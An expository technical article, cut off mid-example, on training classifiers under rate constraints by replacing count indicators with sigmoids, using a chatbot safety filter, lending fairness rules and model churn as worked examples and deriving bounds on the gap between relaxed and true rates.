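# Sigmoid relaxation of hard constraints in machine learning: what the trained model satisfies and how that differs from the original constraint

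## Limits on counts, and why gradient training cannot use them directly

Sigmoid relaxation is a way to train a machine-learning model under a limit on how often it makes a certain decision. A bank may have to approve loans at similar rates for two groups of applicants, and a hospital may want a screening model to catch at least 95% of tumours. Both requirements are limits on counts. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all current models, makes many small changes to a model's parameters, each in the direction that lowers some function fastest, but a count has no such direction. The usual remedy replaces each yes-or-no decision in the count with a value from a smooth S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, and limits the total of those values. A model trained this way meets the limit on the smoothed total but may not meet the limit on the count.

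### A filter that may block 5% of harmless messages

A chatbot might have a filter that screens incoming messages and blocks those asking for help with something dangerous. The filter will sometimes block a harmless message by mistake, and its operator wants this to happen to at most 5% of harmless messages.

A limit on a rate needs to specify which inputs are counted. When Anthropic released its language model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said that they trigger on average in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes sessions in which the safeguards were right to trigger, so it does not measure the share of harmless messages they catch. Biology users were affected most, because the company chose at launch to block almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a retrained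 classifier that cut biology-related "fallbacks", in which the system hands a query to a less capable model, by about 85%.

To write the operator's limit down, suppose the filter computes a real number f(x; θ) for each message x, where θ stands for all the parameters of the model. This number is the score. The filter blocks the message when the score is above a threshold, here 0. The indicator I(f(x; θ) > 0) equals 1 when the score is above the threshold and 0 when it is not. For a collection of N harmless messages, the limit is

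(1/N) · Σ I(f(x; θ) > 0) ≤ 0.05

where the sum runs over the N messages. With 10,000 harmless messages, the filter may block 500. The left-hand side is the true rate, and the whole inequality is the true constraint. Training then looks for parameters that catch as many harmful messages as possible while respecting it.

Current work on guardrails uses the same notation. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) writes the missed-attack rate and the share of benign queries let through as averages of indicators, so a 5% cap on blocked benign queries becomes a benign pass rate of at least 95%. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) controls the rate at which legitimate inputs trigger an intervention. At a prevalence of 2%, its calibration step removed 25 false-positive reviews per 10,000 emails. Neither method has to differentiate a count, because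 the first searches over the wording of a prompt and the second calibrates a classifier that is already fixed.

Moving the threshold after training only picks a point on a trade-off that training has already fixed. Training under the limit can improve the trade-off around the point that matters. Mozer, Dodier and colleagues showed this in *Prodding the ROC Curve* (2001) for telecommunications companies that wanted to find customers about to leave. With the share of leavers identified at 50%, training aimed at that point raised the share of staying customers correctly identified by about 0.01. They estimated that a gain of that size made a company's retention effort 8% more profitable.

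### Other requirements of the same form

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, gave limits of this kind the name "rate constraints". Write p⁺(D) for the share of a dataset D that the model classifies as positive and p⁻(D) for the share it classifies as negative. A rate constraint puts a ceiling on a weighted sum of such shares, possibly over several datasets:

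Σ (αₖ · p⁺(Dₖ) + βₖ · p⁻(Dₖ)) ≤ κ

The filter is the simplest case, with one dataset (the harmless messages) and κ = 0.05. Recall, the share of truly positive examples that the model classifies as positive, is p⁺ on the examples labelled positive. Cotter and colleagues imagine a classifier that awards free school lunches and must have at least 95% recall on the neediest students.

Demographic parity requires that two groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. A weaker version follows the "80% rule" in US law. *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (Goh, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) expresses it as p⁺(B) ≥ 0.8 · p⁺(A), meaning that members of group B must receive positive decisions at least 80% as often as members of group A.

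Churn is the share of examples on which a new model decides differently from the model it replaces. It fits the same form, since it is the number of examples that the old model rejected and the new one accepts, plus the number that went the other way, divided by the total. Goh and colleagues give an example of why a developer would limit it. Suppose the old model is 70% accurate and the new one 75%. If the two differ on 5% of examples and the new model is right on all of those, about a dozen fresh labels are enough to establish that it is better. If they differ on 55% of examples, with the new model right on 30% and the old one right on 25%, the same conclusion takes closer to 1,000 labels. Measuring churn requires no labels, so a developer can constrain it on a large unlabelled dataset.

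Constraints of this kind appeared in statistics and operations research before they were named in machine learning. In statistics, the Neyman-Pearson approach to hypothesis testing caps one kind of error and minimises the other. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, apply this approach to learned classifiers, name spam filtering as a use, and trace the theory back to work by Cannon and colleagues in 2002. In operations research, chance-constrained programming, which Charnes and Cooper introduced in 1959, looks for the cheapest plan that keeps the probability of some failure below a set level. This constraint has the same form because the probability of an event is the average of its indicator, and Cao and Zavala (2020) write it that way in *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs*. In 2016, Goh and colleagues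 grouped the machine-learning cases under the name "dataset constraints" and gave an algorithm for linear classifiers. The 2018 work renamed them and extended the method to neural networks.

### Why the gradient is zero

Suppose five harmless messages have scores −2.0, −1.2, −0.4, 0.3 and 1.5, and training adjusts a single parameter b, which the filter adds to every score. At b = 0 the filter blocks two of the five, so the true rate is 0.4. Raising b to 0.1 changes every score, but none crosses the threshold, so the rate stays at 0.4. Only when b passes 0.4 does the message with score −0.4 cross the threshold, and the rate jumps to 0.6. If b decreases from 0 instead, the rate stays at 0.4 until b reaches −0.3, then drops to 0.2.

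The true rate is therefore a step function of b, with a derivative of zero between jumps and no derivative at them. With a billion parameters instead of one, the true rate is still constant over whole regions of parameter space and jumps at their borders. In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) describe the gradients as "zero almost everywhere" and conclude that no one should expect a gradient-based method to succeed. Giving the constraint more weight does not help, because adding even 1,000 times the true rate to the training loss adds zero to the gradient, and the model trains as if the limit did not exist.

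More data does not help either. With 10,000 messages, the staircase rises in steps of only 0.01 percentage points, but it is still flat between them. In an infinite population with smoothly spread scores, the true rate would be smooth, and its derivative would depend on the density of scores at the threshold. But training estimates the gradient by averaging over examples, and each example contributes zero, so the estimate is zero however many examples are used.

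One way to work with the count itself is to give each example a yes-or-no variable and solve the resulting integer program. Cao and Zavala note that for nonlinear problems this program becomes large and non-convex. Another way is to search without gradients. Mozer and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm on a model with no hidden layer and a few dozen inputs. It did well on one of their two targets and poorly on the other, and the only explanation they could offer was that a continuous space is difficult to search without gradient information. Either approach seems unlikely to work for a modern neural network.

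### The sigmoid and the relaxed constraint

The common solution is to keep the form of the constraint and replace the indicator with the function

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · s))

where s is the score and a is the slope, a positive number that sets how steep the curve is. The sigmoid is close to 0 for very negative scores and close to 1 for very positive ones, and passes through one half at the threshold. A larger a makes it more like a step. Mozer and colleagues used this function with a slope of 10. Averaging the sigmoid over the harmless messages gives the relaxed rate, and the relaxed constraint for the filter is

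(1/N) · Σ σ(f(x; θ)) ≤ 0.05

For the five messages, the two kinds of rate come out as follows.

| Score | Indicator | Sigmoid, a = 1 | Sigmoid, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.400 | 0.429 | 0.394 |

The relaxed rate responds to small changes. At slope 1, raising b by 0.1 raises the relaxed rate by about 0.018, so its gradient is nonzero and gradient descent can use it. However, the relaxed rate differs from the true rate. The relaxation gap, defined as the true rate minus the relaxed rate, can be positive or negative. If the limit were 0.42, this filter would satisfy the true constraint but violate the relaxed one at slope 1. If the limit were 0.395, it would violate the true constraint but satisfy the relaxed one at slope 10.

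Other functions, called surrogates, can also replace the indicator. Rigollet and Tong use convex surrogates such as the hinge, which lie on or above the indicator everywhere, so a model that keeps the surrogate average under the limit also keeps the count under it. The plain sigmoid does not guarantee this, because it lies below the indicator for every score above the threshold. Goh and colleagues use a ramp, a straight line cut off at 0 and 1, and their classifier makes a positive prediction at random with the probability given by the ramp. The smoothed rate is exactly the expected rate for a classifier that decides this way, but an approximation for a filter that compares a score with a threshold.

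Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan say that an equilibrium of training on the sigmoid version satisfies the relaxed constraint "instead of the *actual* constraint" that the operator wrote. In their longer paper of the same year, Cotter and colleagues add that the result may fail the original constraint or over-constrain the model. A filter with a relaxed rate of 5% and a true rate of 7% breaks the operator's rule. If its true rate is 2% instead, it stays further below the limit than it needs to, and probably lets through harmful messages that it could have caught within the limit.

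### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Gradient descent minimises a single function, so the constraint has to enter that function somehow. The standard way is the Lagrangian, which for the filter is

L(θ, λ) = loss(θ) + λ · (relaxed rate(θ) − 0.05)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is never negative. Training minimizes L over θ and maximizes it over λ. When the relaxed rate is above 0.05, the bracket is positive and L grows without bound as λ increases, so no such θ can be a solution. When the rate is below 0.05, L is largest at λ = 0, where only the loss remains.

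In practice the two changes alternate. After each gradient step on the model, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (relaxed rate − 0.05))

where η is a step size. With η = 10, a relaxed rate of 8% raises λ by 0.3, so the next model step puts more weight on blocking fewer harmless messages. A relaxed rate of 4% lowers λ by 0.1, and the weight shifts back towards catching harmful ones. If λ comes to rest at a positive value, the relaxed rate must be exactly 5%, since any other value would move λ again. The true rate appears nowhere in this loop.

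One can also read the procedure as a game in which one player picks the model parameters to make L small and the other picks the multiplier to make L large. For neural networks, this Lagrangian game may have no stable outcome with a single model, and the theorems then concern a random mixture of several models. The model player needs derivatives of the constraint, but the multiplier player needs only its value and so can use a count directly. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan exploit this difference.

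### Why a constraint and not a fixed penalty

A simpler method is to choose a weight c in advance and minimise loss + c · relaxed rate. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, note that this is the Lagrangian method with the multiplier's step size set to zero. The objective no longer contains the 5% limit. The weight only sets the trade-off between blocked harmless messages and missed harmful ones, so the developer has to guess which weight will produce 5%. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a weight that came within one percentage point of that target took seven full training runs.

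Sometimes no penalty weight gives the right solution. Their example minimises cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The solution is where sin(x) = ε. But cos(x) + c · sin(x) is concave over the whole interval, so its minimum is always at one of the ends. With c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. With c above 1 it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint more strictly than necessary, since sin(x) is 0 rather than ε. The Lagrangian method finds the right point, but only with a damped multiplier update.

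The better argument for limits on counts is that they are easier to interpret than penalty weights. Cotter and colleagues observe that a requirement of 80% recall in India means the same thing whether the classifier has one such requirement or a hundred, whereas penalty weights interact in unexpected ways. Ramirez and colleagues add that anyone can check a stated limit and see when it is relaxed, while lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. They also caution that a soft preference may work better as a penalty, and that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data.

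Relaxation weakens the argument from meaning, because the stated limit then applies to the smoothed quantity. In one of their own experiments, a network had to give class 0 an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of the penalty weights they tried produced an average of 70%, while the Lagrangian method did so across a wide range of step sizes. But an average predicted probability is a relaxed rate. A network that gives class 0 a probability of 0.7 on every example meets the target exactly, and if it always picks the likelier class, it assigns 100% of the examples to class 0.

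## How far the sigmoid rate can be from the true rate

For the network that gives class 0 a probability of 0.7 on every example, the gap is 30 percentage points, because each example counts as 0.7 in the relaxed rate and as 1 in the true rate. For any set of scores, averaging this difference over the examples gives the size and direction of the gap. The derivations below start from the definitions and have no published source unless the text names one.

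### The gap, input by input

It helps to write the slope outside the sigmoid from here on, so that σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) and an input with score s adds σ(a·s) to the relaxed total. If s is above the threshold, the indicator is 1 and the sigmoid falls short of it by 1 − σ(a·s), which equals σ(−a·s). If s is below the threshold, the indicator is 0 and the sigmoid overshoots by σ(a·s). In both cases the size of the error is σ(−a·|s|), so

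relaxation gap = (1/N) · Σ sign(sᵢ) · σ(−a·|sᵢ|)

where the sign is +1 for scores above the threshold and −1 for the rest. The sigmoid undercounts positive decisions and overcounts negative ones. Each error is close to 0.5 at the threshold, 0.12 where a·|s| is 2, and 0.007 where it is 5.

These errors cancel in the sigmoid rate when they have opposite signs. With 50 scores at +0.1 and 50 at −0.1, the sigmoid rate at slope 1 and the true rate are both 50%, although the sigmoid miscounts every input by 0.475. A small gap between the two rates is therefore weak evidence that the scores are far from the threshold.

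When the errors do not balance, a model can satisfy the relaxed constraint while violating the original, or the reverse. Suppose a filter may block at most 20% of harmless messages, and two candidate filters give 100 harmless messages the following scores.

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 30 at +0.2, 70 at −5 | 15 at +5, 85 at −2 |
| True rate | 30% | 15% |
| Relaxed rate, a = 1 | 17.0% | 25.0% |
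| Relaxed rate, a = 10 | 26.4% | 15.0% |

At slope 1, Filter 1 passes the relaxed test even though it blocks 30 messages and the rule allows only 20. Its blocked messages count for only 0.55 each, or 16.5 in total, and the other 70 add about 0.5, so the relaxed count is about 17. Filter 2 satisfies the rule but fails the relaxed test because its 85 unblocked messages add 0.12 each, or about 10 in total, to the relaxed count.

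At slope 10, the relaxed constraint gives the correct result for both filters. The gap for Filter 2 is almost zero. Filter 1 still has a gap of 3.6 points because a score of 0.2 is close to the threshold even for the steeper curve. Under a limit of 28%, Filter 1 would satisfy the relaxed constraint but violate the original one.

### At most twice the limit

There is a ceiling on how badly a filter like Filter 1 can break the rule. For any score above the threshold the sigmoid is at least one half, so twice the sigmoid is at least 1. For any other score, twice the sigmoid is at least 0. Hence I(s > 0) ≤ 2·σ(a·s) for every input, and averaging over the inputs gives

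true rate ≤ 2 · relaxed rate

A relaxed rate of at most c therefore guarantees a true rate of at most 2c, at any slope and for any distribution of scores. A filter trained to meet a relaxed limit of 5% blocks at most 10% of the harmless messages in the training data. No smaller factor works in general. If slightly under 10% of the harmless messages score just above the threshold and the rest score far below it, the relaxed rate is about 5% and the true rate is almost 10%.

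The argument also covers lower limits, such as a minimum recall, when applied to the miss rate. If relaxed recall is at least 95%, the relaxed miss rate is at most 5%, so the true miss rate is at most 10% and true recall is at least 90%. The argument also applies to churn, because churn is a sum of shares with positive weights. If relaxed churn is 5%, true churn is at most 10%.

An operator who needs the true rate to stay within 5% could train with a relaxed limit of 2.5%. This would increase the waste seen in Filter 2, which has no comparable limit. If every harmless message scores just below the threshold, the relaxed rate is close to 50% even though the filter blocks none of them.

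This factor of two is well known in the theory of majority votes, which compares following the majority of a collection of simple classifiers, called voters, with drawing one voter at random for each input. If a share σ(a·s) of the voters would block a message, the random draw blocks it with probability σ(a·s), and the majority blocks it exactly when s is above the threshold. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) proves that the majority's error rate is at most twice that of the random draw. The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity with average m reaches a level t in at most a share m/t of cases. Here the quantity is the sigmoid and t is one half.

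*On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) notes that the factor-of-two bound becomes uninformative once the random draw's error rate exceeds one half, and that it ignores how the voters' errors overlap. The paper also restates a second-order version, which for the sigmoid is true rate ≤ 4 × the average of σ(a·s)². This version is tighter when many inputs each contribute a little. If every message has a sigmoid value of 0.05, the true rate is 0, the factor-of-two bound allows up to 10%, and the second-order bound allows up to 1%. For Filter 1 at slope 1, where the contributions are large and few, the second-order bound is slightly looser, at 36% against 34%.

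### No such ceiling for a difference between groups

Many fairness rules limit the difference between two rates, but a small difference between the relaxed rates does not guarantee a small difference between the true rates. Suppose a lender scores every applicant in group A at +0.01 and every applicant in group B at −0.01. At slope 1, the relaxed approval rates are 50.25% and 49.75%, a difference of half a percentage point, while the true rates are 100% and 0%. This can happen with a steeper sigmoid too, because at any finite slope, scores close enough to the threshold make the relaxed difference arbitrarily small.

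The minus sign is what defeats the earlier argument. Goh and colleagues point out that any limit on a combination of rates has an equivalent form with only positive weights, since the positive and negative shares of a dataset add up to 1. A rule that p⁺(A) may exceed p⁺(B) by at most 0.05 becomes

p⁺(A) + p⁻(B) ≤ 1.05

Doubling the right-hand side of this version gives 2.10, but a sum of two shares can never exceed 2, so the guarantee excludes nothing. The 80% rule has the same problem. Its positive form is 0.8·p⁺(A) + p⁻(B) ≤ 1, and the left side cannot exceed 1.8, so doubling the limit to 2 excludes nothing. The factor of two is useful only where the limit in the positive form is small compared with the left side's maximum.

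The error in the relaxed difference between two groups' rates is the gap in group A minus the gap in group B. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, derive this expression for a general surrogate and call it the "surrogate-fairness gap". Equal gaps cancel, so the relaxed difference is correct however wrong each rate is. In the lending example, the gaps have opposite signs, so their sizes add up to an error of 99.5 points.

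Yao and colleagues also state a bound that the lending example contradicts. They claim that if every sigmoid value is within γ of its indicator and the relaxed difference is at most ε, then the true difference is at most ε/2 + γ. In the example, ε is 0.005 and γ is 0.4975, so the bound is 0.5, but the true difference is 1. The proof treats the surrogate as an odd function, one that changes sign when its input does, but a sigmoid with values between 0 and 1 is not odd. The gap formula gives a correct bound. Each group's gap is at most γ in size, so the true difference is at most ε + 2γ, and the example reaches this bound exactly. The corrected bound is useful only when γ is small, which requires scores to be far from the threshold.

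### When the scores are spread out

The worst cases so far all crowd many inputs into a narrow band next to the threshold. A real model evaluated on varied data usually spreads its scores more evenly, and then the gap shrinks as the slope grows. To make this precise, let p(s) be the density of the scores, meaning the share of inputs per unit of score, and suppose that p is nowhere higher than B. Adding up the sizes of all the errors, with no allowance for cancellation, gives

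∫ p(s)·σ(−a·|s|) ds ≤ 2B · ∫₀^∞ ds / (1 + exp(a·s)) = 2B·ln 2 / a

The gap is at most this total, 2B·ln 2/a, and for a single rate the bound can be halved. The sigmoid rate undercounts above the threshold by at most B·ln 2/a and overcounts below it by at most the same amount. These errors have opposite signs, so the gap lies between −B·ln 2/a and +B·ln 2/a. For a difference between two groups' rates, the errors in the two rates can add up, so the full bound of 2B·ln 2/a applies.

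For example, a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has a peak density of about 0.4. At slope 10, the gap in a single rate is at most 2.8 percentage points, and the error in the difference between two groups with this distribution is at most 5.5 points. At slope 1 these bounds are ten times larger, so they are nearly useless for a limit of 5%.

If the density is also smooth, the gap is usually much smaller than the bound, and its sign is predictable. Pair each score s above the threshold with its mirror image −s below it. Their errors have the same size and opposite signs, so only the difference in density between them matters:

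gap = ∫₀^∞ [p(s) − p(−s)] · σ(−a·s) ds

The weight σ(−a·s) is negligible beyond a few multiples of 1/a. Within that short range a smooth density is close to a straight line, so p(s) − p(−s) is about 2s·p′(0), where p′(0) is the slope of the density at the threshold. The integral of s/(1 + exp(a·s)) from 0 to infinity is π²/(12a²), and therefore

gap ≈ π²·p′(0) / (6a²)

If the density of scores rises through the threshold, more inputs lie just above it than just below, so the undercount exceeds the overcount and the true rate is higher than the relaxed rate. If the density falls, the relaxed rate is too high. A filter that should rarely block harmless messages often has a falling density, with most of its scores well below the threshold and a thinning tail above it, so the relaxed constraint is stricter than the rule. Filter 1 is an exception because its scores have a second cluster just above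 the threshold. A relaxed high-recall requirement also tends to be too strict, because most positive examples score above the threshold, so the density rises through it and the true recall is higher than the relaxed recall.

How much too strict the relaxed constraint is depends heavily on the slope. Normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1.645 give a true rate of 5%. At slope 10, the formula gives a gap of −0.28 percentage points, so the relaxed rate is 5.28%. At slope 1, the straight-line approximation no longer holds, and numerical integration gives a relaxed rate of about 20%. Reducing the relaxed rate to 5% without changing the spread requires lowering the mean to about −3.4. The filter would then block about 4 in 10,000 harmless messages, while the rule allows 500.

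The same formula appears in statistics as the bias of a smoothed count. *Boundary-free Kernel-smoothed Goodness-of-fit Tests for Data on General Interval* (Fauzi and Maesono, 2020) gives the bias of a distribution function estimate that replaces the jump at each data point with a smooth step of width h. Up to smaller terms, the bias is (h²/2)·f′(x)·∫v²K(v)dv, where f is the density of the data and K is the derivative of the smooth step. For the sigmoid, h is 1/a and the integral is π²/3, which reproduces the formula above. Their formula holds for any symmetric K, so switching to another symmetric surrogate changes the size of the leading term but not its sign.

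The physicist Arnold Sommerfeld published this expansion in 1928. In physics, the sigmoid describes how electrons fill energy levels, and temperature corresponds to 1/a. The derivation in *Liouville Field Theory* also splits the integral at the threshold and gives the same constant, π²/6.

If the density jumps from p₋ just below the threshold to p₊ just above it, the leading term becomes (p₊ − p₋)·ln 2/a, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/a. This would happen if the scores had a hard lower limit at the threshold. Fauzi and Maesono study the corresponding problem in statistics, where smoothing spreads weight beyond the range of possible data values. In their simulations with 50 uniform draws between 0 and 1, transforming the data before smoothing removed this edge effect and reduced the average squared error by a factor of about 20.

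### A slope means nothing without the scale of the scores

All these formulas treat the scores as given, but training changes their scale. Multiplying the weights and bias of a network's last layer by 10 makes every score ten times larger without changing any decision, since each score stays on the same side of the threshold. The relaxed rate does change, because σ(a·10s) is the sigmoid at slope 10a. The effect of the slope depends only on its product with the scale of the scores, so a slope of 10 gives a steep sigmoid for scores between −5 and 5 but a nearly flat one for scores between −0.01 and 0.01.

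A model can therefore go from violating the relaxed constraint to satisfying it without changing its decision on any input. Filter 2 has a relaxed rate of 25.0% at slope 1, above the limit of 20%. Doubling its scores lowers the relaxed rate to 16.5%, and it still blocks the same 15 messages. Here the rescaling corrects a false alarm, but it can also hide a real violation. Filter 1 has a relaxed rate of 26.4% at slope 10 and correctly fails. Dividing its scores by 10 lowers the relaxed rate to 17.0%, so the filter passes even though it still blocks 30 messages out of 100. Scaling the scores up far enough brings the relaxed rate close to the true rate, and scaling them down far enough brings it close to 50%.

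Comparing slopes between papers also requires care, because the sigmoid may be applied to different quantities. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, train a classifier to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and require the predicted rate in each racial group to be at most one percentage point above the overall predicted rate. They replace the indicator with a sigmoid of slope 8, applied to the model's output probability minus 0.5. That probability is itself a sigmoid of an underlying score and changes a quarter as fast as the score near the threshold, so the slope with respect to the score is about 2 there.

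Because the model's outputs are probabilities between 0 and 1, each contributes at least σ(−4), or 0.018, and at most 0.982 to the relaxed rate. So no model could meet a 1% limit on a single relaxed rate, even if it never made a positive prediction. Chamon and colleagues avoid this problem because they constrain a difference between rates, in which the 0.018 cancels.

One way to fix the scale is to apply the sigmoid to the distance between the input and the decision boundary, as Yao and colleagues do. For a linear classifier, this distance is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, so multiplying the weights by 10 leaves it unchanged. The distance is much harder to compute for a deep network.

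### The system that the relaxed constraint describes exactly

The sigmoid gives the exact expected rate for a classifier that acts on each input with probability σ(a·s), so the relaxed constraint is the true constraint, in expectation, for that classifier. The ramp that Goh and colleagues use also gives the exact expected rate for a randomised classifier. The sigmoid classifier uses one trained model and makes a fresh random draw for each input, unlike a mixed equilibrium, which randomises over several models.

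The actual share varies around its expectation, but only slightly on a large dataset. With 10,000 harmless messages and a relaxed rate of 5%, the random filter blocks 500 on average, with a standard deviation of at most 22.

If the sigmoid output is treated as the probability of a random decision, the earlier examples contain no error until someone adds a threshold. A random version of Filter 1 would block each message at +0.2 with probability 0.55, which would block about 17 messages in total and obey the 20% rule. The lender that scores group A at +0.01 and group B at −0.01 would approve about half of each group at random, so the two approval rates would be almost equal. Thresholding at deployment instead approves everyone in group A, who each had a 50.25% chance of approval, and refuses everyone in group B, who each had a 49.75% chance.

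The size of this change has a simple expression. Let T be the true rate, m₊ the average sigmoid value among inputs above the threshold, and m₋ the average among the others. Then

relaxed rate = T·m₊ + (1 − T)·m₋

and thresholding replaces m₊ with 1 and m₋ with 0. For Filter 2 at slope 1 these averages are 0.993 and 0.119, so nearly all of its gap comes from messages that the random version would sometimes block and the thresholded one never does. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) uses the same split to relate a fixed classifier to a randomised one, separating the inputs that the fixed classifier gets right from those it gets wrong.

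Goh and colleagues observe that the thresholded and random interpretations are identical during training and differ only when someone uses the classifier. They tried both, with a limit on churn, on a Google model that decides whether to show a user an interface element. On the training data, the random classifier's churn was extremely close to the target. The thresholded classifier's churn was well below it for all but the lowest target, as one would expect if few examples lie near or beyond the threshold on the side that counts as a change.

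The exact interpretation does not extend to requirements on ratios, such as precision, the share of positive decisions that are correct. Goh and colleagues turn a precision requirement into a limit on rates by multiplying through by the denominator. After relaxation, the limit applies to a ratio of two expected counts, which is not the same as the expected precision. Suppose a classifier always flags one truly positive example and flags one negative example half the time. Its precision is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5, so its expected precision is 0.75, but the ratio of expected counts is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

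An operator could close the gap by deploying the random version, but there are good reasons not to. Bastian and colleagues point out that a medical diagnosis, for example, should be the same every time for the same patient. Goh and colleagues found that thresholded classifiers performed better in practice, with a significant margin in the churn experiment. With a random safety filter, someone can also resend a blocked message. If the filter blocks a harmful message with probability 0.88, the message has a 72% chance of getting through at least once in ten independent attempts.

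## What training on the relaxed constraint settles on

The relaxation gaps so far were for models whose scores were given. Training chooses the scores by searching for a stable outcome of the game between the model parameters and the multipliers. Cotter and colleagues prove what such an outcome guarantees in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*. Their theorem holds for any constraint functions, so applying it to the sigmoid versions shows which guarantees survive the relaxation. The numbers in the worked examples below come from direct calculation unless the text names a published source.

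### The equilibrium theorem

Write g₀(θ) for the objective, such as the share of harmful messages that a filter misses, and g₁(θ), ..., gₘ(θ) for the constraints, each arranged so that gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0 means that the model satisfies it. The 5% filter has one constraint, the blocked share minus 0.05. With m constraints, the Lagrangian becomes

L(θ, λ) = g₀(θ) + Σ λᵢ · gᵢ(θ)

and the theorem limits the sum of the multipliers to some number R.

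Training passes through a sequence of models θ₁, ..., θ_T and multipliers λ₁, ..., λ_T. The theorem turns the sequence into one randomised model θ̄, which uses each of the T models with equal probability. It also uses the average multipliers λ̄, whose sum is ‖λ̄‖. The sequence is an approximate mixed equilibrium, with error ε, if

max over λ* of average L(θₜ, λ*) − min over θ* of average L(θ*, λₜ) ≤ ε

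This means that neither player could gain more than ε by switching to the best fixed choice. Two bounds follow:

E[g₀(θ̄)] ≤ g₀(θ*) + ε, for every model θ* that satisfies all the constraints

E[gᵢ(θ̄)] ≤ ε / (R − ‖λ̄‖), for every constraint i

The second bound is useful only if the average multipliers stay below the cap. They do if some model θ′ satisfies every constraint with room to spare, so that gᵢ(θ′) ≤ −γ for some positive γ. In that case

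‖λ̄‖ ≤ (ε + B) / γ

where B is the range of the objective, its largest possible value minus its smallest. A developer who knows γ and B can therefore choose a large enough R in advance.

### The proof

Since L is linear in the multipliers, averaging it over λ₁, ..., λ_T gives its value at λ̄. The equilibrium condition then implies that, for every allowed λ* and every θ*,

E[L(θ̄, λ*)] − L(θ*, λ̄) ≤ ε

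All three results come from choosing λ* and θ* well.

To bound the objective, we set λ* to zero and let θ* be any model that satisfies the constraints. The first term becomes E[g₀(θ̄)]. The second is at most g₀(θ*), because the multipliers are never negative and the constraint values at θ* are never positive. Rearranging gives the first bound.

To bound the violations, average the inequality over choices of θ* drawn from the same mixture as θ̄. The objective cancels and leaves

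Σ (λ*ᵢ − λ̄ᵢ) · E[gᵢ(θ̄)] ≤ ε

Let v be the largest average violation, and suppose it is positive. If λ* puts the whole budget R on the constraint with that violation, the λ* part equals R·v, while the λ̄ part is at most ‖λ̄‖·v. So (R − ‖λ̄‖)·v ≤ ε, which is the second bound.

To bound the multipliers, we again take λ* = 0, and we take θ* = θ′. The constraints then contribute at most −γ·‖λ̄‖ to L(θ′, λ̄), so E[g₀(θ̄)] − g₀(θ′) + γ·‖λ̄‖ ≤ ε. The two objective values differ by at most B, which gives the third bound.

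For the 5% filter, B is 1, because the objective is a share. A filter that scores every harmless message far below the threshold has relaxed and true blocked shares of almost zero, so γ is about 0.05. If ε is 0.01, the average multiplier is at most about 20. With R set to 40, the constrained rate, averaged over the mixture, exceeds its limit by at most 0.05 percentage points.

Reaching an ε that small could take a long time. Cotter and colleagues analyse an algorithm in which each round finds a model within ρ of the best one for the current multipliers, then takes a gradient step on the multipliers. After T rounds, ε is at most ρ + R·G·√(2/T), where G bounds the size of the multiplier gradient. For the filter, G is 0.95, and even with ρ equal to zero, the bound guarantees an ε that small only after about 29 million rounds, each containing a complete training run. This is a worst-case figure,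 and the theorem does not cover real training, which takes only one gradient step on the model per round. Cotter and colleagues state that this has no guarantee on a non-convex problem.

### Putting sigmoids into the theorem

The proof does not use derivatives, so it would apply to counts. Cotter and colleagues make the same point in their longer 2018 paper, noting that if a procedure could minimise any weighted sum of the objective and the constraints, there would be no need to relax the constraints.

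When the gᵢ are relaxed constraints, the theorem guarantees that the mixture satisfies them on average, up to a small error, and does about as well on the objective as the best single model that satisfies them. Neither guarantee involves the true rate. For a limit on a single rate, the factor of two derived earlier still applies, because it holds for each model and so for their average. A relaxed limit of 20% therefore keeps the average true rate below 40%, but a relaxed limit of 80% doesn't restrict the true rate at all, because twice 80% is more than 100%.

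The guarantee about the objective is also much less useful, because it compares the mixture with models that satisfy the relaxed constraint rather than the original one. Filters 1 and 2 showed that neither set of models contains the other, so training may reject the best model that the operator's rule allows and may prefer one that the rule forbids.

The multiplier also responds to the relaxed constraint, not the original. At an exact equilibrium, a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality, a rule known as complementary slackness. In the proof, setting λ* to zero in the inequality where the objective cancelled shows that this rule holds approximately. With one constraint, the average multiplier times the average slack is at most ε. If the filter's relaxed rate is 4% under a limit of 5%, the slack is 0.01, and the average multiplier must shrink to zero as ε does.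 The true rate could still be 7%. Training would then minimise the loss as though the operator had set no limit, and nothing in the procedure would lower the true rate.

### A cut-off under a 20% limit

The whole outcome can be calculated for a small problem. Suppose a lender rates applicants by a number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and approves those whose x is above a cut-off b. The score is x − b. The lender wants to approve as many applicants as possible, so the objective is to minimize b between 0 and 1. The lender may approve at most 20% of applicants.

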